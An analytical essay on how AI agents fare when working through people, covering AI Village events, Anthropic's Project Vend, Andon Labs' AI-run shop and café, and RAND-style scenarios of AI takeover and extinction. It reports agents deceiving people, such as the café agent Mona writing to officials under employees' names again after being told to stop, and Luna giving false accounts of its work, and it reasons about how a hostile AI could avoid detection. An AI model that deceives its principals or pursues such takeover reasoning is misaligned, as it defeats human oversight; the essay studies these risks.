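AI Digest runs the AI Village, an online project in which several models from different companies pursue a shared goal. Each model has its own computer with internet access, and they share a group chat that visitors could also join in the early trials. In May 2025, four agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco on 18 June to hear the story and vote on how it should continue. AI Digest's timeline of the project, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), lists attendance as about 25.

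Finding a venue caused most of the trouble. OpenAI's o3 began the search with a budget it had made up, and the agents sent venues only eight emails in 26 days. One negotiation reached a price of $7,500, but the agents had no money. They also could not make phone calls. By day 20, AI Digest had told them to stop looking and pick a park. The agents also spent four days searching for a list of 93 contacts that o3 had made up, although several people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

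People supplied much of what the agents lacked. A visitor to the chat offered to phone a library for them, then pointed out that they could book it online. Someone else told them their sign-up form was broken. AI Digest provided a person to film the event. Larissa Schiavo, a volunteer who answered a request on Twitter, hosted it. Other visitors wasted the agents' time, for example by encouraging them to look at pictures of cats.

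AI Digest set a similar task in June 2026 with newer models and much more support. Its summary in *Organise an event!* (2026) was written by a language model and may contain errors.

| | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About five weeks | Less than a week |
| Budget | None | $1,000 |
| Human help | Chat visitors, AI Digest staff and a volunteer host | An experienced event organiser for a week, her friends and AI Digest staff |
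| Venue | A public park | A hall that the organiser suggested and rented |
| People who came | 23 | 15 |

The newer agents were better at preparing. One noticed a wrong street address before it went onto the flyers. Another reviewed the materials as a shy guest might and found several faults, which the agents fixed the same day. But Schiavo, now the official organiser, had paid for the hall on the first afternoon, so these agents never had to do the task that the earlier ones had failed at.

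On the night, the agents missed cues, and one went silent twice when its turn came. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, three agents each gave a different wrong answer. A fourth agent was absent because Anthropic had suspended access to its model after an export control directive from the US government. More than 70 people had signed up, but only about one in five came. People often sign up for free events and don't attend, whoever organises them, and a better model could do only a little to change that.

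The agents had more trouble with a task that required a precise result. In September 2025, six of them tried to run an experiment on how far people trust recommendations from an AI. Tekofsky reports in *Research Robots* that they recruited 39 participants in two weeks but forgot to include the condition the experiment was meant to test. According to AI Digest, they had calculated that they needed 126. In their first design, the agents promised payment, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which they could provide, so the organisers suggested a simpler one. The organisers also reminded them that they could recruit through Twitter, email and human helpers, and these methods worked best. One agent could not recruit because LinkedIn, Reddit and Twitter had banned it.

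### Project Vend

Running a shop is a longer test, because the same agent has to deal with the same customers week after week. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers by text message. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop when the agent asked and, without telling it, also acted as its wholesaler.

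Claudius quickly found suppliers, even for unusual requests, but the shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that costs $15 online. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Anthropic's employees persuaded it to give them discounts and free goods. They also started a craze for tungsten cubes, which Claudius sold for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that a 25% employee discount made little sense because almost all the customers were employees, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

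For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the companies gave Claudius newer models and better tools, including stock records that showed what each item had cost. They also required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Weekly losses became rare, and the business opened branches in New York and London. Results improved partly because customers had grown tired of pressing for discounts. Claudius still could not pay for anything without human involvement.

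The companies also added a second agent as chief executive to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The new agent ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. An AI system that supervised its work with copies of itself could have the same problem, since the copies would tend to miss the same mistakes.

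Employees who no longer wanted discounts found other ways to exploit the agents. One convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and in the confusion Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff had won the job. Another got both agents to agree to fix a price for onions to be bought in January, which American law has banned since 1958. The agents dropped the plan only when a colleague told them about the law. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered the person who had reported it a job as a security guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay was below California's minimum wage.

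An AI agent running a machine in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom went bankrupt after reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Anthropic suspects that many of these failures occurred because training the models to be helpful made them too eager to please. A model trained differently might negotiate harder. But customers in both places kept looking for new weaknesses, and the second phase's improvements worked much better with honest customers than with those trying to cheat.

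### A shop and a café with human staff

Andon Labs later let agents manage employees. In April 2026, it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles, games and snacks. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage. The rent alone would use up the $100,000 in just over 13 months.

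Luna accomplished a lot through other people. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and chose whom to hire. It found painters and contractors on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and reviewed their work. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name, lists deals with local artists and a new book club among the results of Luna's first 13 days. It also mentions suppliers who stopped replying.

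Andon Labs, the company behind the agent, handled what the agent could not. It signed the lease, obtained the permits and is the workers' legal employer. Fortune (2026) reports that the company built in protections for the workers, and its staff deal with personnel matters such as pay for a shift that Luna has cancelled. The workers therefore did not have to trust an AI system to pay them.

Some of Luna's mistakes were ones a new manager might make, such as ordering too many kinds of scented candle and scheduling too few staff for the busy weekend hours. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that Luna gave false accounts of what it had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI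 store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had lost track of the policy it had written and needed a reminder before it acted. Luna's poor memory probably let the lateness continue for longer.

The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April, according to Bloomberg figures in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna estimated that it needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, half of it for rent. It also forecast a profit within three months, but the founders called that unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. A reporter from the news site SFGate visited in September and found no customers and a business losing money fast, according to Slashdot.

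These losses are weak evidence about Luna's ability. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs did not give a human manager the same lease and budget for comparison. The company also gains from publicity whether or not the shop sells anything. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing. But the founders told *Observer* they want to find out what the agent can and cannot handle.

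Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, with an agent called Mona in charge and human baristas. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. By May, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*.

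Mona's response to slow officials was more worrying. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. After the company told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name. An agent can therefore try to reduce friction by deceiving the people who cause it. The company noticed both times, and could read everything Mona wrote.

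### Marketplaces where agents hire people

An agent without a company behind it would have to find its own helpers. RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, lets agents search for people, give them tasks such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building, and pay them, usually in cryptocurrency. The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile shows only that someone has signed up, and there is little evidence about completed jobs.

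It is also unclear how many of the employers are agents. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 job offers on the site and found that 99 had come through the interfaces that software uses. A person may still have had the idea for some of those 99. heise online's *Rent a human* confirms that humans write some of the requests and describes others as nonsense probably meant to feed the excitement about AI agents.

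Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* reports that in February 2026 some jobs attracted several applicants but nobody completed them. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 parcel collection that drew 30 applicants and remained undone. If these reports are typical, the site had plenty of willing workers in its early weeks, and the difficulty came after people applied, in choosing a person, explaining the job, checking the result and paying.

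Even a finished job can go wrong at the last of these steps. An agent hired a man from Mexico to release a captured lobster into the sea, and he recorded every stage of the journey. Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*, which relays a report by the magazine Futurism, says human operators supervised the whole process and told the agent what the pictures and videos showed, though they maintained that the agent had made most of the decisions. The system showed that the man had been paid, but he said he had received nothing for two days' work. He had no way to check on his employer either, which is the principal-agent problem from the worker's side.

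On the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, RentAHuman describes more useful work, including a laundromat with an AI manager and the collection of training data for robotics companies. These are the company's own claims, but they are plausible. Data collection suits this kind of hiring because each task is small and the employer can check it from a recording.

### A single yes and steady work

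AI systems look strongest when they make single requests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes how the agents of the AI Village raised $2,000 for charity in 2025.

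Donating takes little effort. People can decide in minutes, a payment company transfers the money, and the donor doesn't have to do anything more. A fundraiser can also succeed when most people don't give, as long as there are more to ask.

A café needs the same barista to come in every morning, understand what the manager wants and point out problems, such as the lack of a stove. The manager has to remember earlier requests while making new ones each day. A persuasive message may get someone to accept the job, but it doesn't make the instructions sensible or give the person the skill to carry them out. A laboratory trial with novices has tested this. Pressure doesn't always work either. In a UK test in July 2026, an agent pressured a software maintainer, who refused.

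The Halloween parade that Yudkowsky and Soares cite did not involve even a single request from an AI system. On 31 October 2024, a large crowd gathered in the centre of Dublin for a parade that a website had listed but nobody had organised. People ran the website, and its owner said afterwards that his staff had listed the parade by mistake and had used AI to help with the writing. Search engines and social media then spread the listing. AI may have helped to produce the text, but no AI system was working to draw a crowd, chose the place or detected that anyone had come, so AI did not cause the gathering in any sense relevant to indirect control.

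The parade still drew far more people than the AI Village did in five weeks of trying. Many people in Dublin already wanted to see a free Halloween parade, whereas hardly anyone in San Francisco already wanted to hear a story by five language models. An AI system that asked people only for things they were about to do anyway would meet little friction, but it would also have little choice about what they did.

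### Which failures better models reduce

Later trials had fewer problems with invented facts and careless pricing. Most weeks, Claudius no longer lost money, and the account of the 2026 event describes nothing like the four-day search for the imaginary contacts. It is hard to say how much the models contributed to this, because the organisers improved the tools, instructions and human support at the same time.

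AI agents' memory and perception were still weak in 2026. Newser's *At This Cafe, the Staff Is Human but the Boss Is AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs' staff blame the café's ordering mistakes on the agent's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Luna's trouble with its own attendance policy looks similar. The café's agent might not have ordered eggs if it had been able to see the kitchen. These are faults in the agents and their equipment, so later models may well overcome them.

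The agents were not at fault when guests signed up but stayed at home, suppliers stopped replying and the employee came late. A better planner could allow for such problems by inviting more guests, keeping a second supplier or hiring a spare worker, but this would cost money and make the plan harder to keep secret. As models improved, this friction would shrink more slowly than the agents' own errors.

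Unlike these agents, a hostile system would have no friendly company to sign a lease, employ the workers or rescue it from a bad contract. But it might attract fewer pranks if it passed for a human manager, since many of the people who tricked Claudius did so because they knew it was an AI and found it funny. Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI. It told one applicant that it had no face only after the applicant apologised for not being able to see its face because the camera was off.

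Secrecy would be harder to keep if the helpers behaved as they did in these trials. The man with the lobster and the café's baristas had no reason to keep quiet. He posted about the lobster online, and they showed customers Mona's strangest purchases in a shelf display called the "Hall of Shame".

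## Know-how that is not written down

A person who agrees to help an AI system may lack the skill to do the job, and written instructions do not always supply it. Much practical skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and have not fully written down. A baker can feel when dough is ready but would struggle to explain that feel to someone who had never touched dough.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi define tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words and that perhaps nobody can, according to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. If people just haven't put it into words, an AI system could ask them about it or watch them work, and then tell others. But if it can't be put into words, the system would need helpers who already had the skill or had time to practise.

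### The TEA laser

In January 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was fairly small and cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build a TEA laser. In the summer of 1971, he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed their sources in North America. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff who had spent time there. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed, and the builders had to call or visit again. Two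 attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser also failed. One British group made what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up.

The written accounts were inadequate partly because some scientists withheld details from their rivals, and partly because nobody had thought to mention other details. In a later interview with Physics Today, Collins gives the example of a large capacitor, a part that stores electric charge. Someone working from the circuit diagram would put this heavy object on the bench, but then the wire to the electrode would be too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

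Sometimes even the successful builders did not know what mattered. One laboratory gave others the equations for the shape of its electrodes and led them to believe the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice found the electrodes impossible to make. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly by hand, and an American laboratory built one with pieces of aluminium banister rail.

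An AI system that has read everything about a device is in some ways like the informants who knew all the details but had never built one. It might still do better than they did, because physicists already understood the effect of a long wire and a careful adviser could have warned about it. But an adviser who relied on the builders' own account of the electrodes would have repeated their mistake.

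Collins says the case is probably unusually good at showing tacit knowledge, because the field was so new that few scientists had learned the relevant skills in their training. He also accepts that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without instruction. A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. The missing know-how might therefore have delayed a capable team by a matter of months.

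Delays can also be much longer. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Russian measurement of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses. Western scientists did not repeat it until 1999, about 20 years later, and Collins attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### Nuclear and biological weapons programmes

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that weapons expertise can be lost. If experienced designers retire without training anyone, their successors will have to reinvent part of the work, even if they have all the documents.

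Their evidence includes early attempts to copy the American atomic bomb. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the design. With Stalin's full support, Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Missing know-how does not account for all of this time, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war.

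Excellent scientists also underestimated the practical work. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised a colleague not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. Any planner, human or AI, that knows the theory well but has little experience of the work could make the same mistake.

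MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that they found nothing to rule out people making a crude weapon fairly quickly if they were willing to take short cuts. Lost expertise would therefore be a weaker barrier to someone who didn't need a good design.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University, reaches similar conclusions about biological weapons. For her 2015 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and examined archives. She concludes that biological weapons programmes were slow and expensive and rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, whatever their budgets.

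Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* includes the case of a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and a plant in Kazakhstan had to produce. She reports that the plant's staff received detailed instructions but could not produce the weapon until some of its designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years, for a total of five.

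She argues that no single person has all the necessary knowledge. Individuals have skills they may not be aware of, and a team develops shared knowledge that disappears when the team breaks up. An organisation's working habits also affect how well people learn from each other. An AI system that recruited one expert from a laboratory would therefore gain only part of what that laboratory could do.

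In a 2012 article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley finds the same obstacles in South Africa's programme and in Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and says that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge further. Even the threat of an inspection could make a programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy documents. A plotter who keeps helpers apart to prevent leaks also prevents them from teaching each other. Copies of an AI model could reduce this problem by sharing what each helper reports, but helpers can report only what they notice and manage to describe.

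These cases are good evidence that the need for tacit knowledge makes secret technical work slower and less reliable, but weaker evidence that it makes such work impossible, since the Soviet plant eventually produced the weapon.

### How long laboratory skills take to learn

Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI argues that biology works by apprenticeship. Even moving a small amount of liquid accurately with a pipette takes practice. Olvera says in *Tacit Knowledge* that students sometimes try more than 50 times before they get it right.

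Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. They write for SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They warn against relying on people's inexperience as a security measure, because a dangerous project may not need the hardest skills.

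The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because a student can make 50 attempts with a pipette in a few days. The more important disagreement is about how often a project runs into a problem that only an expert can solve. Jia and colleagues' estimates, which come from their combined 60 or so years of laboratory experience, do not settle that question.

### A trial with 153 novices

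In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could help beginners do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience took part in an eight-week trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

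Four people with access to the models (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with access succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with access having no effect or even making success less likely. People with access also tended to get further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

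The result is strong evidence against a dramatic benefit from these models under these conditions. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people without the models and 40.4% of people with them would complete the core sequence. Only four of the 77 people with the models completed it, so the true rate for that group is unlikely to be above about 13%.

The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit, because the researchers calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had to decide for themselves what to ask, and had no help outside the sessions. An AI system directing a helper could ask the questions itself, choose someone with experience and keep working on the problem for longer than eight weeks.

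### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The participants' low completion rates were partly due to bad advice, so they can't be attributed entirely to a lack of tacit knowledge. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The reanalysis examined a task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the work by hand. In the original analysis, 56 people with access to the models had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed during the hands-on work.

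The notebooks showed that many people had also requested the wrong materials and used them. Only 29 people had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical work may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The higher figure could be misleading too, because people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the notebooks show that planning went wrong more often than the original count suggested.

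Rodriguez and colleagues say 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think a trial with newer models could find a larger benefit. Nobody seems to have published such a trial yet. Better advice would not prevent the errors people make with their hands, which were common even among the 29.

Novices also failed to get the most out of language models on tasks that involved no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of eight sets of such tasks in biology. But the models often did better alone than with a novice. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, novices with models scored 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% by themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Working through a novice therefore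 roughly halved the models' score before any physical work began, because the novice did not know what to ask or which answer to trust.

### Restarting the chip factories

If a takeover removed the people who make computer chips, the AI system would depend on factories that nobody else knew how to run. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss this problem in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* as part of a debate about when AI systems could sustain themselves without human labour.

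Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine, and much of this is not in any textbook.

Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI systems to do this work, because automating it would be profitable. She adds that if some knowledge was still missing, a sufficiently capable system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

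Cotra's first reply depends on how much companies would gain from automation. Lee suspects that factories have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly for repairs and other problems. Cotra answers that demand for AI chips is growing faster than supply, which puts great pressure on companies to build more factories, and that a shortage of trained staff makes this harder. Lee agrees that companies will try to automate more, but they have the most reason to automate common and expensive tasks, while a restart could depend on a repair that someone makes once every few years. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, adds that chip factories need supplies from many other industries, where the incentive to automate may be weaker.

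Trial and error would recover some of the missing knowledge. The atomic bomb programmes are a rough comparison, since capable scientists with a detailed design still took about as long as the original developers. Restarting Lee's factories would be easier because the machines would already exist and would once have worked. But a modern chip goes through hundreds of steps over weeks or months, so the result of a change may take a long time to appear. The system would also need working computers and power throughout the restart.

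Neither of them offers data on how long a restart would take, and Lee says he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view about what automation would gain. His scenario is also extreme. An AI system that foresaw the problem could keep the staff working, or spend years recording what they did before trying to replace them. This would take time and require the factories' owners to cooperate, but the system wouldn't have to rediscover everything.

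### Guidance by camera and earpiece

Cotra suggests that an AI system might manage with unskilled people by watching through cameras on their heads and telling them what to do through earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can. He expects it would take far more people than the thousand she first mentions, and he hopes they would refuse.

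Live guidance could solve some of the problems in the laboratory trial. A beginner would not need to know what to ask, because the system could see a mistake and correct it within seconds. It could also compare video from many sites and notice that the capacitor was closer to the electrode in every laser that worked. For know-how that an observer can see and describe, live guidance would be much more useful than a written manual.

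An AI system that guides a person by camera would help less with skills that depend on touch. A camera does not show how hard someone is pressing, and a person who knows exactly what to do may still need days or weeks of practice to do it well. The system would also need to know what a healthy culture or a properly adjusted machine looks like, and it could learn this only from records of successful work.

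The laboratory trial gives a little indirect evidence on visual help. About 60% of the participants with access to the models uploaded images for the models to examine, but those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Participants chose which still photographs to send and when, so this result is weak evidence about continuous guidance by a newer model. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, which suggests that seeing a technique matters. Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented reality, which displays instructions over what the user sees, might help, but they did not test it.

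Robots are another way to reduce the need for practical skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and operate the instruments. The person who requests an experiment needs less of this skill, but the system still depends on the skills of people who prepare the materials and deal with some equipment failures, as in the laboratory that GPT-5 directed.

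## Detection and resistance: what scenario studies conclude

An AI system's plan that survives delays, errors and unskilled helpers can still fail if people notice and resist it. Nobody can test this directly, so researchers write scenarios in which an AI system attacks humanity and look for the steps where people could stop it. RAND produced the most detailed of these studies, but critics say RAND addressed the wrong question.

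### RAND's three scenarios

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in May 2025. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, Vermeer explains that they tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and did not count disasters that left survivors.

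The RAND researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the routes they considered: a government could give AI a part in launch decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could seize control without permission. Vermeer thinks that even launching every warhead in the world would probably leave survivors, because people are so numerous and widespread. However, Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports that a study in *The Lancet* counts nuclear war as an extinction threat this century, though an unlikely one.

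Vermeer and colleagues could not determine whether engineered pathogens were likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves during a severe pandemic, so the AI would have to reach them in some other way.

The third scenario was malicious geoengineering, in which someone deliberately overheats the planet with industrial gases. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but they were unsure how AI would help cause it.

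They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and that the attempt would fail if any were missing:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

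Vermeer writes that each scenario would be extremely hard to carry out and that none could happen by accident. He does not think it absurd to say that AI could one day kill everyone, but he opposes halting AI development as a precaution because people value its benefits. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent warming gases and improve pandemic surveillance. These measures would make an attack harder for both humans and AI.

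The hypothesis was hard to refute because a scenario that remained uncertain could not disprove it. The study therefore gives good reasons to expect difficulty but does not show that friction would defeat every attempt. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Vermeer called predictions of AI-driven extinction "prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. The same objection applies to predictions that an AI would fail, which are also untestable.

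### Large effects take time and leave signs

Friction accounts for only part of the difficulty RAND describes. If a nuclear war would leave survivors, its effect is limited even when the plan works perfectly. Launch safeguards are a source of friction, and RAND judged them strict enough to stop AI from causing a launch at present. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) adds that this could change if governments build AI models into the decision chain or the models gain unauthorised access.

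Friction matters most in the geoengineering scenario. Production on that scale would take a long time and involve many plants and workers, and the climate would start to change well before the planet became uninhabitable. The AI would have to hide its purpose, the production and the effects throughout the project. If people discovered any one of these, they could still close the plants.

The risk of discovery grows quickly with the number of sites in a project and the time it takes. Suppose each site has a 1% chance per month of attracting an inspection that exposes the plan. A project with one site that runs for six months has about a 6% chance of exposure. With ten sites over five years, the chance is 99.8%. The real figure could be much lower if the sites have a convincing cover story, or if their work looks routine to inspectors, as chemical production would at a chemical plant.

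This protection is strongest against plans that are large and slow. A missile launch leaves people almost no time to respond, so the safeguards have to work beforehand. The first clear sign of a pandemic may be that people are already ill. RAND expects people to respond by isolating, which would save some communities but not prevent the catastrophe.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

A month after RAND's study, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that studies threats to humanity's survival, published a reply called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argues that an AI could first take control without killing everyone and then, once people could no longer take control back, cause extinction by any method over any length of time. In a comment, the Observatory adds that there would be "no hurry", because the AI would have billions of years.

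Its main example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed 1,150 people. The Netherlands, which had 9 million inhabitants, then surrendered. On these figures, killing about 0.01% of the population was enough to make the country surrender.

That figure doesn't account for the military force behind the bombing. German troops had invaded four days earlier, and the Dutch had good reason to expect that more cities would be bombed. The example shows how few people an army may have to kill once it has aircraft and soldiers, but not how hard it is to acquire such a force. An AI system would have to obtain one through the intermediaries discussed so far. The occupation also ended after five years because the Netherlands had allies who were still fighting, whereas a takeover has to be irreversible.

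The Observatory suggests that an AI might not need much force. It could manipulate people's beliefs through the media until they no longer wanted to resist, or steal money from banks and hire people to do what it needed. Both routes depend on people. The Observatory doesn't estimate how long either would take or how likely it would be to fail, and it acknowledges that the idea is speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it.

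The Observatory's stronger objection is that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. Even if all three failed, a fourth might work. The Observatory also points out that RAND's full study gives a more worrying assessment than Vermeer's article. The study treats two of the three routes to nuclear war as serious risks and discounts them as extinction threats only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

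A LessWrong commenter defends RAND's narrower question. RAND deliberately studied methods that might cause extinction, so the commenter thinks the Observatory "moves the goalpost" by bringing in loss of control. The commenter adds that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should describe a strategy that would work. Another reader also asks for a concrete example.

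The Observatory answers that control makes killing easier. A ruler can order some of its subjects to kill others or to make weapons under a false pretext, and past genocides needed little technology. This is a good answer to the claim that loss of control is irrelevant, since much of the difficulty RAND found comes from people who isolate themselves or fight back. But the Observatory hasn't described how the AI would gain control.

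### Extinction and takeover

Much of this dispute arises because RAND measured the difficulty of extinction and the Observatory is concerned with takeover. A takeover makes some of RAND's requirements easier to meet:

| RAND's requirement for extinction | What a takeover would need instead |
|---|---|
| The objective of killing everyone | An objective that power would serve |
| Control of systems that could kill everyone | Enough control to defeat or deter resistance |
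| Help from people, and secrecy until everyone is dead | Help from people, and secrecy until they can no longer reverse the outcome |
| Survival without human maintainers | People who keep working, by choice or under threat |

The last row makes the largest difference. An AI that took control could keep the workforce that supplies its power and spare parts, which RAND's hypothetical AI would destroy. It would also not have to find the last isolated survivors, so RAND's evidence about how hard they would be to reach is almost irrelevant to takeover.

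But "no hurry" applies only after a takeover. Before that, the AI would still need intermediaries. It might wait years for a good opportunity, but once people noticed the attempt, it would have to succeed before they could stop it.

Takeover also need not lead to extinction. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* describes other possibilities, such as people gradually handing over decisions until they can no longer direct their own future. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, follows the order the Observatory expects, with superintelligent systems first pushing people aside and then, by the mid-2030s, exterminating them as an inconvenience.

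Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A system that could hide its actions, evade oversight and resist shutdown would be harder to detect and stop, so it would face less of the friction described here.

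### Fodor on how people write scenarios

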